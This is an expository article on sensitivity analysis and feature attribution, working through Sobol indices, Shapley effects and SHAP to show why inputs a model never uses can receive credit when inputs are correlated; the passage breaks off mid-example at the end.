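# Telling exogenous inputs from influential ones with feature attribution when inputs are dependent

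## What does it mean for an input to be exogenous to a model?

In sensitivity analysis, the branch of statistics that traces uncertainty in a model's output back to its inputs, an input is called exogenous if the model never uses it. Feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in the model's output. Machine-learning researchers might use it to find how much an applicant's income and postcode each contributed to a bank's refusal of a loan. Sensitivity analysts, who use much of the same mathematics, might want to know which uncertain settings in a reactor simulation account for most of the spread in its results. In both fields, inputs are rarely independent, and common attribution methods can credit an exogenous input because it is correlated with one that the model does use.

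### Models, inputs and attributions

We write the model as Y = G(X), where X = (X₁, …, X_d) is a list of d inputs and G is a rule that turns them into one number, Y. G may be a simulation code or a trained machine-learning model. It is deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same output. The randomness comes from the inputs, which have a joint distribution that describes how often each combination of values occurs. Hart and Gremaud note in *Robustness of the Sobol’ indices to marginal distribution uncertainty* that this distribution is typically unknown and that the analyst has to choose it from limited data or knowledge.

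Two inputs are dependent when knowing the value of one changes the odds for the other. Foucault, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2023), in *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, studied NCICT, a program that calculates the radiation dose an organ absorbs during a CT scan. Its inputs include the patient's age and the points where the scan starts and ends. A scan cannot end above its starting point, and a scan of a newborn cannot end 165 centimetres below the top of the head, so these inputs are dependent before anyone collects any data. Dependence can also come from the way people make or measure things. Clouvel, Iooss and Chabridon (2025), in *Importance measures with dependent inputs*, describe an optical filter whose manufacturing process makes the errors in its thirteen layers highly correlated. They also describe a nuclear reactor in which engineers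 measure the power of some fuel assemblies and use those measurements to reconstruct the power of the rest.

A local attribution divides a single prediction, such as the brain dose NCICT calculates for one child, among the model's inputs. A global attribution divides a quantity that describes the whole model, usually the variance of its output. For NCICT, it attributes part of the variation in dose across all the children to age and part to the machine settings.

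### Three senses of the word

In sensitivity analysis, an input is exogenous when it does not appear in the deterministic model (Foucault and colleagues). In *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, Cho and Joseph (2026) also call such inputs "inactive". They call the inputs that the model does use "active" or "endogenous", for which a plainer word is influential.

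Other fields use "exogenous" differently. In causal modelling, a variable is exogenous when its value comes from outside the system under study. Rainfall is exogenous to a model of wheat prices because the wheat market doesn't affect the weather, although rainfall affects the harvest and therefore the price. In econometrics, a regressor is exogenous when it is uncorrelated with the regression's error term, which is the part of the outcome that the regressors leave unexplained.

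Under either of these definitions, an exogenous variable can matter a great deal. Andrews, Barahona and colleagues (2024), for example, write of "exogenous controls in the model". In *Identification with possibly invalid IVs*, Bruneel-Zupanc and Beyhum (2024) treat "exogenous" and "excluded" as separate conditions on an instrumental variable, which economists use to isolate a causal effect. The econometric term "excluded", meaning that a variable has no direct effect on the outcome, is closer to what sensitivity analysts mean by "exogenous".

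The clash is a nuisance in practice because sensitivity analysts also use regression models. Clouvel and colleagues use the model Y = Xβ + ε and assume E[ε|X] = 0, which means that the error averages zero whatever the inputs are. Cho and Joseph make the same assumption for noisy data. An econometrician would call every input in those models exogenous, including the ones with the largest coefficients.

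### L²-exogeneity

Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, turned the informal notion into a definition. Take a group E of inputs, and write X_notE for all the inputs outside it. The group is L²-exogenous to G if there is a function f such that

Y = f(X_notE) almost surely.

Someone who knows every input except those in E can still work out the output exactly. "L²" means that the square of f must have a finite average. "Almost surely" means that the equation may fail only on combinations of inputs whose total probability is zero.

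Herin and colleagues require more than one such function. For every subset B of E, it must be possible to write the output as a function of the inputs outside B. The case B = E implies the others, because a function of the inputs outside E is also a function of any larger set containing them. (The formula in their preprint has an indexing error. It defines f as a function of the inputs outside E but applies it to the inputs outside B. Correcting either index gives the same exogenous groups.) They also assume that no input is a deterministic transformation of the others. Without this assumption, there can be several equally good answers about which inputs are exogenous.

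In their abstract, Herin and colleagues gloss an exogenous input as one that the model's structural equations do not explicitly include. That gloss concerns the written formula. The formal definition concerns the output, and the two can disagree. Suppose that

G(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + max(0, x₂ − 10),

and that X₂ varies between 0 and 10. The formula contains x₂, but its second term is zero for every combination that can occur. So Y = X₁, and X₂ is exogenous. The set of combinations that can occur is the support of the input distribution. If X₂ reaches 12 in some new population, the support has grown and X₂ becomes influential, although nobody has touched the code.

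The strength of a correlation, by contrast, makes no difference as long as the support stays the same. If two inputs have a joint normal distribution, raising their correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 makes some combinations rarer but none impossible, so an input that was exogenous before remains exogenous.

This fails when the correlation is exactly 1. Cho and Joseph consider the model y = x₁ + x₂ + 0x₃ + … + 0x_p with all p inputs perfectly correlated. If the inputs also have the same mean and variance, they are all equal, so 2x₃ gives exactly the same output as x₁ + x₂. No amount of data on inputs and outputs could show which coefficients in the formula were zero. This is a good reason to define exogeneity by the output. An analyst with a black box usually has no formula to read, and two programs that agree everywhere on the support produce identical data.

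### Proxies and suppressors

Whether a model uses an input is a separate question from whether that input, by itself, helps to predict the output, and all four combinations of answers occur.

| | Informative about the output on its own | Uninformative on its own |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses it (influential) | Ordinary influential input: floor area in a model of house prices | Suppressor: the weight of the empty bowl when a cook weighs flour |
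| The model does not use it (exogenous) | Proxy: the number of people wearing gloves, next to a model of heating costs | Irrelevant input: last week's lottery numbers, next to either model |

The proxy is the easier of the two middle cases. Suppose a program calculates a household's heating costs from the outdoor temperature and the thermostat setting. The number of people wearing gloves in the street plays no part in the calculation, but it rises in cold weather, as heating costs do, so someone could make a fair guess at the bill from the glove count alone. The count adds no information about the bill once the temperature and thermostat setting are known.

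The suppressor is the opposite case. A cook weighs flour in a bowl, and the amount of flour is the scale reading minus the weight of the empty bowl. As long as the cook does not pick heavier bowls for larger amounts, the bowl's weight alone gives no clue to the amount of flour. But calculating that amount requires both the reading and the bowl's weight. An analyst who screened inputs one at a time for correlation with the output would keep the gloves and discard the bowl's weight.

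### Closed and total Sobol indices

We can answer each of the two questions, at least in terms of variance, with a different Sobol index, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol.

For a group A of inputs, let E[Y|X_A] be the average output given the values of the inputs in A. It is also the best prediction of Y from those inputs alone, if squared error is the yardstick. The closed Sobol index is the share of the output's variance that this prediction captures:

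S^cl(A) = Var(E[Y|X_A]) / Var(Y).

It is 0 when knowing the inputs in A never moves the prediction and 1 when they determine the output completely.

The total Sobol index starts from the other end. Suppose that all the inputs except those in A are known. The index is the share of variance that is still unexplained, on average:

S^T(A) = E[Var(Y|X_notA)] / Var(Y).

The explained and unexplained parts of the variance add up to the whole, so S^T(A) = 1 − S^cl(notA). Herin and colleagues prove that a group's total index is zero exactly when G(X) = E[G(X)|X_notA] almost surely, meaning that the output is a function of the other inputs. A total index of zero is therefore equivalent to L²-exogeneity. A closed index of zero is much weaker evidence about the model. If the weights of the flour and the bowl are independent and normally distributed with equal variances, the bowl has a closed index of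 0 and a total index of 1/2. The glove count has a positive closed index and a total index of 0.

Cho and Joseph explain that with independent inputs, the total index measures everything an input contributes, alone and in interaction with others, but with dependent inputs it measures only the loss from deleting that input while keeping the rest. In their example, Y = X₁ + X₂ with standard normal inputs, each input has a total index of 0.5 when the two are independent. When their correlation is 1, each has a total index of 0, because knowing either input is enough to predict the output perfectly.

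### Cooperative games and the Shapley value

Sobol indices of single inputs do not in general add up to 1, so they cannot serve as shares of the output variance. To get shares, sensitivity analysts borrowed the cooperative game from economics. Such a game consists of a set of players D = {1, …, d} and a value function v, which assigns a number v(A) to every group A of players. An allocation is a rule that divides the value of the full group, v(D), among the individual players. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, credit the statistician Art Owen with the idea of treating inputs as players and using a group's explanatory power, measured by its closed Sobol index, as its value.

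Other value functions give other attributions. *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) describes two for a single prediction f(x). Both fix the inputs in A at their observed values and average the model's output over the absent inputs. The first uses the distribution of the absent inputs given the present ones, and the second uses their distribution without regard to the present ones. With the Shapley value as the allocation, the first gives conditional SHAP and the second gives marginal SHAP, two versions of a very popular attribution method in machine learning. Il Idrissi and colleagues argue that the choice of value function matters more than the choice of allocation, because no allocation can fix values that don't suit the purpose. That seems right, but the allocation also matters a good deal for exogenous inputs.

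Every game has a dual, with the value function

w(A) = v(D) − v(D without A).

The value v(A) is what the group A achieves by itself, and w(A) is how much value the full group would lose without A. If v is the closed Sobol index, w is the total Sobol index.

The best-known allocation is the Shapley value, after the economist Lloyd Shapley. Player i receives

φ_i = Σ [ |A|! (d − |A| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(A ∪ {i}) − v(A) ],

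where the sum runs over all groups A that do not contain i, and |A| is the number of players in A. The formula is easier to grasp as a procedure. Line the players up in a random order, with all d! orders equally likely, and let them join the group one by one. Each player receives the amount by which the group's value rises on his or her arrival, and the Shapley value is the average over all orders. The fraction in the formula is the probability that the players ahead of i are exactly those in A.

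For games in which the empty group has value zero, the Shapley value is the only allocation that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(D).
- Symmetry: two players receive equal shares if they add the same amount to every group that contains neither of them.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any group receives zero.
- Additivity: if a game's value function is the sum of two others, each player's share is the sum of his or her shares in those two games.

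The Shapley effects are the Shapley values of the game with the closed Sobol index as its value function. They add up to 1 by efficiency. They are never negative, because an extra input cannot reduce the variance that a group explains. A game and its dual have the same Shapley values, so using the total Sobol index as the value function gives the same effects. Herin and colleagues warn that other allocations need not be the same for a game and its dual.

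The null-player axiom guarantees zero attribution only for an input that adds nothing to any group of inputs, including the empty group. It doesn't guarantee zero for an exogenous input that is a proxy, because a proxy predicts the output by itself and so adds something to the empty group.

### A worked example with independent inputs

Let Y = 2X₁ + X₂ + X₁X₂, where X₁ and X₂ are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The three terms are uncorrelated and have variances 4, 1 and 1, so Var(Y) = 6. The best prediction of Y from X₁ alone is 2X₁, which has variance 4, so the closed index of X₁ is 4/6 = 2/3. The best prediction from X₂ alone is X₂, which has variance 1, so the closed index of X₂ is 1/6. The total index of each input is 1 minus the closed index of the other.

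The Shapley effect of X₁ is the average of what X₁ adds in each of the two possible orders. It adds 2/3 if it comes first and 1 − 1/6 = 5/6 if it comes second, so the average is 3/4.

| | X₁ | X₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed Sobol index | 2/3 | 1/6 | 5/6 |
| Total Sobol index | 5/6 | 1/3 | 7/6 |
| Shapley effect | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1 |

The closed indices leave out the interaction term X₁X₂, which accounts for 1/6 of the variance, and the total indices count it twice. The Shapley effects give half of it to each input. Iooss and Prieur point out that for independent inputs the Shapley effect always lies between the closed and the total index, as it does here, but that dependence can push it outside those bounds.

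A third input, X₃, that is independent of the other two and unused by the model adds nothing to any group, so its Shapley effect is zero. When all the inputs are independent, the variance splits into non-negative pieces, one for each group of inputs that act together, and the Shapley effect divides each piece equally among the group's members. An input with a Shapley effect of zero therefore has no share in any positive piece, so its total index is also zero and it is exogenous. An analyst who knows the exact Shapley effects of independent inputs can thus identify the exogenous ones as those with an effect of zero.

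## Why does an input the model never uses receive credit?

An unused input is guaranteed to have a Shapley effect of zero only if it is independent of the other inputs. Iooss and Prieur worked out the simplest case in which the unused input depends on another. Their model, Y = X₁, returns its first input and ignores the second, X₂. Both inputs are standard normal (mean 0, variance 1), with correlation r.

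### The calculation for two inputs

We need the closed Sobol index of every group. Anyone who knows X₁ knows the output, so the index is 1 for X₁ alone and for the two inputs together. The best prediction of X₁ from X₂ is rX₂, which has variance r², so the closed index of X₂ is r². The empty group has an index of 0. The inputs can arrive in two orders:

| Order of arrival | X₁ adds | X₂ adds |
|---|---|---|
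| X₁, then X₂ | 1 | 0 |
| X₂, then X₁ | 1 − r² | r² |
| Average (the Shapley effect) | 1 − r²/2 | r²/2 |

X₂ gets all its credit from the ordering in which it is added before X₁. X₁ is still unknown at that point, so X₂ explains part of the variance through its correlation with X₁, and X₁ is then credited only with the rest. X₂ is exogenous at every correlation, yet it receives 12.5% of the variance when the correlation is 0.5, 40.5% at 0.9 and 49% at 0.99, approaching one half. Negative correlations give the same figures because the share depends only on r².

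The null-player axiom still holds, because X₂ adds r² to the empty group and so is not a null player. In larger models, an exogenous input adds nothing to a group that already contains every input the model uses, but it may add something to a group that lacks some of them. It never lowers a group's closed index, so a single positive addition is enough to make its Shapley effect positive.

An exogenous input can receive credit even if it is uninformative by itself. Suppose a program returns the weight of some flour, X₁, and ignores both the weight of the bowl, X₂, and the reading of a slightly inaccurate scale, X₃. The weights of the flour and the bowl are again independent and normally distributed with equal variances, so the bowl's weight alone gives no information about the flour. But someone who already has the scale reading can subtract the bowl's weight from it and get the flour's weight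 almost exactly. In the order X₃, X₂, X₁, the bowl's weight therefore adds nearly half of the variance. It adds nothing in the other five orders, so its Shapley effect, the average over all six, is close to 1/12.

Influential inputs share credit in the same way. For the model Y = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ with the same two inputs, we can rearrange Iooss and Prieur's general formula to read

Var(Y) × Sh₁ = β₁² + rβ₁β₂ − (r²/2)β₁² + (r²/2)β₂²,

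where Sh₁ is the Shapley effect of X₁. The last two terms are transfers. Correlation moves a fraction r²/2 of β₁² from X₁ to X₂, and the same fraction of β₂² in the opposite direction. If the coefficients are equal, the transfers cancel. If β₂ = 0, there is nothing to move back to X₁, and X₂ keeps what it received.

### The same credit in a single prediction

We can repeat the calculation for one prediction with conditional SHAP, whose value function is the average output given the known inputs. Suppose that the two inputs have the values x₁ and x₂. The average output is 0 when we know neither value, rx₂ when we know only x₂, and x₁ as soon as we know x₁. If X₂ arrives first, it therefore adds rx₂ and X₁ adds the remaining x₁ − rx₂. If X₁ arrives first, it adds x₁ and X₂ adds nothing. The averages are

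- X₁ receives x₁ − rx₂/2,
- X₂ receives rx₂/2.

Let r = 0.8, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2. The program returns 1, and conditional SHAP attributes 0.8 of it to X₂, which the program never uses. With x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the program returns 0, its average output, so there is no deviation from the average to explain. Conditional SHAP still attributes 0.4 to X₂ and −0.4 to X₁, as if the two inputs had opposing influences that cancelled out.

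An input's Shapley effect equals the covariance between its conditional SHAP credit and the output, divided by the output's variance. This is because, for any group of inputs A, the covariance of E[Y|X_A] with Y equals the variance of E[Y|X_A]. Here the covariance of rX₂/2 with X₁ is r²/2, as before. An exogenous input with a positive Shapley effect must therefore receive non-zero conditional SHAP credit in some individual predictions.

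Whether a practitioner sees this credit depends on the software. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, compared the value functions that several programs are supposed to use with the ones they actually approximate. KernelSHAP, which works with any model, is supposed to use conditional averages, but it draws the absent inputs without regard to the present ones, which amounts to marginal SHAP. TreeSHAP, which is made for decision-tree models, does estimate conditional averages, but by counting the training examples in each leaf. If no tree splits on X₂, those counts contain no information about X₂, and its credit is zero.

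Other methods model the dependence between the inputs separately and can credit X₂. The credit appears in full when the conditional averages are exact, and the approximations in KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP remove it, so we can't dismiss it as an estimation error.

### Where the credit comes from

In both calculations, the credit for X₂ starts from E[Y|X₂] = rX₂. We could estimate this quantity from a long table of past inputs and outputs, without running the program. We would be comparing cases where X₂ is high with cases where X₂ is low, and these cases also differ in X₁. If we instead ran the program twice, changing X₂ and holding X₁ fixed, we would get the same output both times.

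The value function thus measures what we can learn about the output from an input, rather than what the program does with that input. We can learn about heating bills from the glove count in the same way.

Kumar and colleagues say a feature has "no interventional effect" if changing it alone never changes the output. If such a feature helps predict the features absent from a group, adding it to the group can change the conditional average, and the Shapley value then gives the feature credit for some of that change. They note that some researchers welcome this credit and others find it paradoxical.

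There is some disagreement about the cause. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss, 2021) attributes the behaviour to the Shapley allocation. This explanation has some merit, because the Shapley value gives equal weight to every order of arrival. If an allocation instead gave the order "X₂, then X₁" a probability p, X₂ would receive pr², which is zero when p = 0. But an analyst who sets p to zero has already decided that X₁ is the input that matters. The alternative is to calculate the weights from the game itself, as proportional marginal effects do.

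The Shapley value treats inputs as players in a game, and it does not distinguish between those the model uses and those it doesn't. Herin and colleagues quote Lloyd Shapley, who described the value as an assessment "based on either ignorance or disregard of the social organization of the players".

We can also keep the allocation and change the value function. Under marginal SHAP, X₂ adds nothing to any group in this example, so its credit is zero whatever p is. Either change removes the credit, but the value function seems the better explanation for it, because the Shapley weights are the same for every r and the correlation enters the calculation only through the conditional averages.

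### Larger models

Herin and colleagues calculated the Shapley effects for Y = X₁ + X₂ with an unused third input, X₃. All three inputs are standard normal, and X₃ has correlation r with X₁ and none with X₂. The variance of Y is 2, so X₃ explains a share r²/2 when it is added before X₁. This happens in half of the six possible orders, so its Shapley effect is r²/4. The effect of X₁ falls to 1/2 − r²/4, while the effect of X₂ stays at 1/2. As r approaches 1, the effects of X₁ and X₃ each approach 1/4, and X₂ appears to be twice as important as X₁, although the two enter the model identically.

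Several proxies together can receive more credit than one. Kumar and colleagues show that when one feature is an exact copy of another, conditional SHAP gives different credits depending on whether the analyst lists the copy as a separate feature. Their formula also applies to the Shapley effects of Y = X₁. If a third input, X₃, always equals the proxy X₂, each copy adds r² only when it comes before both X₁ and the other copy. This happens in one third of the orders, so each copy receives r²/3.

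With a correlation of 0.9, X₁ receives 46% of the variance even though it is the only input the model uses, and the two copies together receive 54%. Exact copies break the assumption that no input is a deterministic transformation of the others, but near-copies give nearly the same figures. Kumar and colleagues point out that if a harmless-looking feature correlates perfectly with a sensitive one, two fairness audits of the same model can produce different numbers because only one of them includes both features.

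The credit also turns up in nonlinear models. The Ishigami function is a standard test case in sensitivity analysis:

G(X) = sin(X₁) + 7 sin²(X₂) + 0.1 X₃⁴ sin(X₁).

Herin and colleagues gave the inputs normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation π/3, and they added an unused fourth input correlated with X₁. They estimated the Shapley effects by simulation for values of r from −0.99 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01, and repeated each estimate 200 times to get confidence intervals. The effect of X₄ was zero at r = 0 and as high as that of X₁ at extreme correlations. (Their preprint prints r as the covariance of X₁ and X₄. For a correlation of r, the covariance would have to be r(π/3)².)

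The function is simple enough for us to calculate the exact effects at r = 0 and their limits as r approaches 1 or −1:

| Input | r = 0 | r close to 1 or −1 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 15.3% | 6.9% |
| X₂ | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| X₃ | 4.2% | 5.5% |
| X₄ (unused) | 0% | 6.9% |

At high correlations the unused input, X₄, therefore outranks X₃, which the model does use. The share of X₃ also changes, although X₃ is independent of every other input. X₃ appears in the function only as a multiplier of sin(X₁), which averages zero, so knowing X₃ explains no variance unless we also know something about X₁. When X₄ is correlated with X₁, it provides some of that information. X₃ can then add to the explained variance in an order such as X₄, X₃, X₁, where it would add nothing if X₄ and X₁ were uncorrelated.

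Il Idrissi and colleagues found the same behaviour when the question is whether a system fails. Engineers often care less about the spread of an output than about whether it crosses a limit, such as the height of a dyke. The variable of interest is then 1 if the output exceeds the limit and 0 if it doesn't, and the inputs divide the variance of that yes-or-no variable. In their example,

Y = X₁ + 6X₂ + 4X₃,

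the limit is 16, and a fourth, unused input has correlation r with X₂. All four inputs are standard normal, so Y exceeds 16 about 1.4% of the time.

They evaluated the Shapley effects by numerical integration and found that the share of X₄ rises as r approaches 1 or −1. X₂ has the largest coefficient, so Y rarely exceeds 16 unless X₂ is high. When the correlation is positive, a high X₄ is therefore a warning sign, but an engineer who lowered X₄ without changing X₂ would not prevent any failures.

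Il Idrissi and colleagues strongly advise analysts to examine the correlations between inputs beforehand and to make sure that the study contains no exogenous inputs. Examining the correlations is easy, but ruling out exogenous inputs also requires information about the model. A correlation matrix would show that X₂ and X₄ are correlated, but it would be exactly the same if the model used X₄ and ignored X₂.

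### From regression to "Shapley's joke"

Statisticians had a measure with this behaviour decades before anyone defined Shapley effects. In 1980, Lindeman, Merenda and Gold described a way to divide a linear regression's R², the share of the outcome's variance that the regression explains, among its inputs. Il Idrissi and colleagues explain that this measure, now called LMG, is the Shapley value with R² as the value function.

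Suppose a model has two predictors, X₁ and X₂. Let a be the part of the outcome's variance that only X₁ can explain, c the part that only X₂ can explain, and b the part that either could explain. LMG credits X₁ with a + b/2 and X₂ with c + b/2, each divided by the total variance. If the true coefficient of X₂ is zero, then c = 0, but X₂ still receives credit for half of b. For example, if Y = X₁ and the predictors have unit variance and correlation r, then a = 1 − r² and b = r², so the share of X₂ is r²/2. Adding independent noise with variance s² to the outcome only reduces this share to r²/(2 + 2s²).

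LMG, an importance measure for regression, violates the exclusion property, the requirement that a predictor with a coefficient of zero receive zero importance. Herin and colleagues observe that the Shapley effects violate it too.

Iooss and Prieur called their result for Y = X₁ an "important remark" and did not treat it as a defect. They recommended Shapley effects for deciding which inputs an analyst can fix at a constant value. They reasoned that an input with an effect near zero contributes little through either interactions or dependence.

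Herin and colleagues object that this procedure misses exogenous inputs that are strongly correlated with influential ones. The model doesn't use such an input, so fixing it while the others vary as before would not change the output, but its large Shapley effect would keep it on the list of inputs that seem to matter. They call this "Shapley's joke" and cite their own paper from a March 2022 sensitivity analysis conference for the name.

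## Can the attribution values alone show which inputs are exogenous?

In general, they can't. Two models can have the same inputs and the same Shapley effects even though one uses an input that the other ignores.

### Two models with the same Shapley effects

Let X₁ be a child's height and X₂ the child's age, both rescaled to standard normal variables, with a correlation of 0.8. One model, Y = X₁, returns the child's height. Another returns how tall the child is for his or her age:

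Y = X₁ − 0.8X₂.

The best prediction of height from age is 0.8X₂, so this second model returns the part of height that age doesn't predict. Age is exogenous to the height model. In the height-for-age model it is a suppressor, because age alone doesn't predict whether a child is tall for their age, but we need to know the age to work that out.

Iooss and Prieur derived the Sobol indices of any linear model with two normal inputs. If Y = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ and the inputs have unit variance and correlation r, then for X₁

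- the closed index is (β₁ + rβ₂)² / Var(Y),
- the total index is β₁²(1 − r²) / Var(Y),

and the indices of X₂ follow by swapping the subscripts. With two inputs, these are what an input adds when it arrives first and last, and the Shapley effect is their average.

The height-for-age model has variance 1 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. The closed index of age is (−0.8 + 0.8)² / 0.36 = 0, and its total index is 0.64 × 0.36 / 0.36 = 0.64. The other entries follow in the same way:

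| Model | Input | Adds if first (closed index) | Adds if last (total index) | Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = X₁ | Height | 1 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Y = X₁ | Age | 0.64 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Y = X₁ − 0.8X₂ | Height | 0.36 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Y = X₁ − 0.8X₂ | Age | 0 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Age's Shapley effect is 32% of the output variance in both models. Knowing how the inputs are distributed doesn't help tell the models apart, because both are applied to the same children. Knowing how the output is distributed doesn't help either, because dividing the height-for-age model by 0.6 makes its output standard normal, like the height model's, without changing its Shapley effects.

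The models Y = X₁ and Y = X₁ − rX₂ have the same Shapley effects for any correlation r, not just 0.8. The effects are 1 − r²/2 for X₁ and r²/2 for X₂.

### Why the effects coincide

The two models have the same numbers in the table, but with the "first" and "last" columns swapped. Their games are therefore duals, meaning that the closed indices of one model are the total indices of the other.

A game and its dual have the same Shapley values because the Shapley value gives each order of arrival the same weight as its reverse. If age arrives last in the original game v, it adds v(D) − v(D without age). If we reverse the order and switch to the dual game w, age arrives first and adds w(age), which is by definition the same quantity. Herin and colleagues write this out for every player and every order, and compare it to the difference between building a regression model by adding variables one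 at a time and reducing it by removing them.

Exogeneity depends only on what an input adds when it arrives last. In the height model, age adds 0.64 if it arrives first and nothing if it arrives last. In the height-for-age model, these values are swapped. The average is the same for both models, so it can't be used to distinguish them. Any other allocation that gives a game and its dual the same shares would also fail to distinguish them.

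Every linear model of two standard normal inputs with correlation r has a partner with the same Shapley effects. If the model's coefficients are β₁ and β₂, its partner's are proportional to β₁ + rβ₂ and −(β₂ + rβ₁). When r ≠ 0 and one model ignores an input, its partner uses that input as a suppressor.

Some newer indices have the same problem. *Sharp inequalities between variance-based dependent sensitivity indices and Shapley effects* (Lamboni, 2026) shows that the Shapley effect always lies between two of them, a main and a total index for dependent inputs. But an earlier theorem that Lamboni cites shows that all three are equal for a linear model with normal inputs, as long as no input is an exact linear combination of the others. Both newer indices therefore also give age 0.32 in each model.

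### Why no cut-off works

In the Ishigami example, a strongly correlated unused input outranked one that the model uses, so no threshold on the Shapley effects could have separated the two. The same can happen in a simple linear model. Take

Y = X₁ + 0.5X₃,

where all inputs are standard normal, X₃ is independent of the others, and an unused input X₂ has correlation 0.9 with X₁. The variance of Y is 1.25. Half of the 0.81 that X₂ can explain goes to X₂, and X₁ keeps the rest of its own variance:

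- X₁ receives (1 − 0.405) / 1.25 = 0.476,
- X₂ receives 0.405 / 1.25 = 0.324,
- X₃ receives 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.200.

No threshold discards only X₂, the input the model doesn't use. A threshold below 0.2 keeps all three inputs. One between 0.2 and 0.324 keeps X₂ but discards X₃, which the model does use, and one above 0.324 discards X₂ and X₃. X₂ outranks X₃ whenever r²/2 is greater than b², where b is the coefficient of X₃, so even a modest correlation is enough if b is small.

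The problem arises even with two inputs. In the earlier example of height and age, suppose the model is Y = X₁ + bX₂. When b = 0, the model doesn't use age, but the Shapley effect of age is 0.32. As b decreases from 0, the effect falls to a minimum of 0.20 at b = −0.5 before rising again. The Shapley effect of age is therefore smallest in a model that uses age.

### What a Shapley effect of zero proves

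A Shapley effect of exactly zero proves that an input is exogenous. The effect is a weighted average of what the input adds to each group of other inputs, where every weight is positive and no addition is negative. If the average is zero, every addition is zero, including what the input adds to the group of all the others. That addition is the total index, which is zero exactly when the input is exogenous.

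An effect of zero proves that an input is exogenous and that it adds nothing to any smaller group of inputs. The input therefore isn't a proxy, and it doesn't help any other input act as one. The analyst can drop all inputs with zero effects together, because removing one of them never changes the value of the remaining group.

We can extend the argument to small effects. With d inputs, each input arrives last in a fraction 1/d of the orders, so

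total index ≤ d × Shapley effect.

If a model has 20 inputs and one of them has a Shapley effect of 0.5%, then knowing the other 19 is guaranteed to leave at most 10% of the output variance unexplained, which is a fairly weak guarantee.

Lamboni also derives upper bounds on the newer total indices to make irrelevant inputs easier to find when there are many inputs. Some of these bounds use the model's gradients. Since the total indices are never smaller than the Shapley effects, a bound near zero implies a Shapley effect near zero, and the inequality above then applies. This method can identify an irrelevant input but not a strong proxy, because a strong proxy has a large Shapley effect.

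We can't tell from a positive Shapley effect whether an input is exogenous unless we know that the inputs are independent. An effect of exactly zero would show whether it is, but such zeros are rare in applications where most inputs are correlated.

### Zeros in a single prediction

The argument for zeros fails for conditional SHAP, because a single prediction can be above or below the average and an input's additions can therefore be negative. Let's calculate the credits for the height-for-age model. If we know only the age, the average output is 0. If we know only the height x₁, it is x₁ − 0.8 × 0.8x₁ = 0.36x₁. If we know both, it is x₁ − 0.8x₂. Averaging over the two orders gives

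- height: 0.68x₁ − 0.4x₂,
- age: 0.32x₁ − 0.4x₂.

Conditional SHAP gives age zero credit whenever x₂ = 0.8x₁. For a child with height x₁ = 1 and age x₂ = 0.8, the model returns 0.36 and conditional SHAP attributes all of it to height, even though raising x₂ by 1 with the height unchanged would lower the output by 0.8. Age gets no credit because 0.8 is exactly the age we would expect from the child's height, so learning it doesn't change the prediction.

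Zeros can also arise because positive and negative additions cancel out, and this happens even when the inputs are independent. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, give an example with two independent inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. With one choice of their free parameter, the model returns

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
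| 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The credits in the last row are measured from the average output, which is 0. Knowing x₁ = 1 raises the average to 1, and knowing x₂ = 1 raises it to 2. So X₁ adds 1 if it comes first and −1 if it comes second, which averages to a credit of 0. X₂ adds 2 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, which averages to a credit of 1. Yet when x₁ = 1, the output is 1 whatever X₂ is. Létoffé and colleagues call X₂ irrelevant to this prediction, which is a narrower claim than exogeneity because X₂ matters a great deal when x₁ = 0. The example still shows that we can't tell which input determined a prediction by checking which credits are zero.

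### From one prediction to a table of predictions

How many SHAP values would be enough to tell the height model from the height-for-age model? We again divide the height-for-age model's output by 0.6 so that both outputs have variance 1.

The attribution values for one prediction are not enough to show which inputs are exogenous. For a child with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, both models return 1, and conditional SHAP attributes 0.8 to height and 0.2 to age in both. In the height model, age adds 0.4 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second. In the height-for-age model, these amounts are reversed.

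The credits for a whole population of children are not enough on their own either. In both models, the credits for height and age are jointly normal with mean zero, variances of 0.52 and 0.16, and a covariance of 0.16. A scatter plot of one credit against the other would look the same for both models. So would a bar chart of the average absolute SHAP values, which are about 0.58 for height and 0.32 for age.

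We can tell the models apart if each pair of credits is listed with the child's height and age. The credits for a prediction add up to its difference from the average output, so if we also know that average, we can calculate the output for each child. Children of the same height but different ages have the same output in the height model and different outputs in the height-for-age model. A table that covers every combination of height and age in the support recovers the whole model there, but it does so through the sums of the credits, so a plain list of inputs and outputs would work just as well.

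### Discarding features with low average SHAP values

People often average each feature's absolute SHAP values over many predictions and discard the features with the lowest averages. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) asked whether this is safe with marginal SHAP, which they say is the more widely used version. They counted a feature as safe to discard if inputs that agree on all the other features always give the same output, which is essentially what it means for the feature to be exogenous.

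They found that even an average of exactly zero does not rule out that the output depends on a feature. In their counterexample, the possible combinations of two features form a ring in the plane. Marginal SHAP mixes the values of different data points, so it also runs the model on combinations outside the ring, which never occur. They used a linear program to choose the model's outputs outside the ring so that one feature's SHAP value was zero everywhere on the ring, although the output on the ring clearly depended on that feature.

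We can check a smaller version by hand. Let the combinations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) be equally likely, and let

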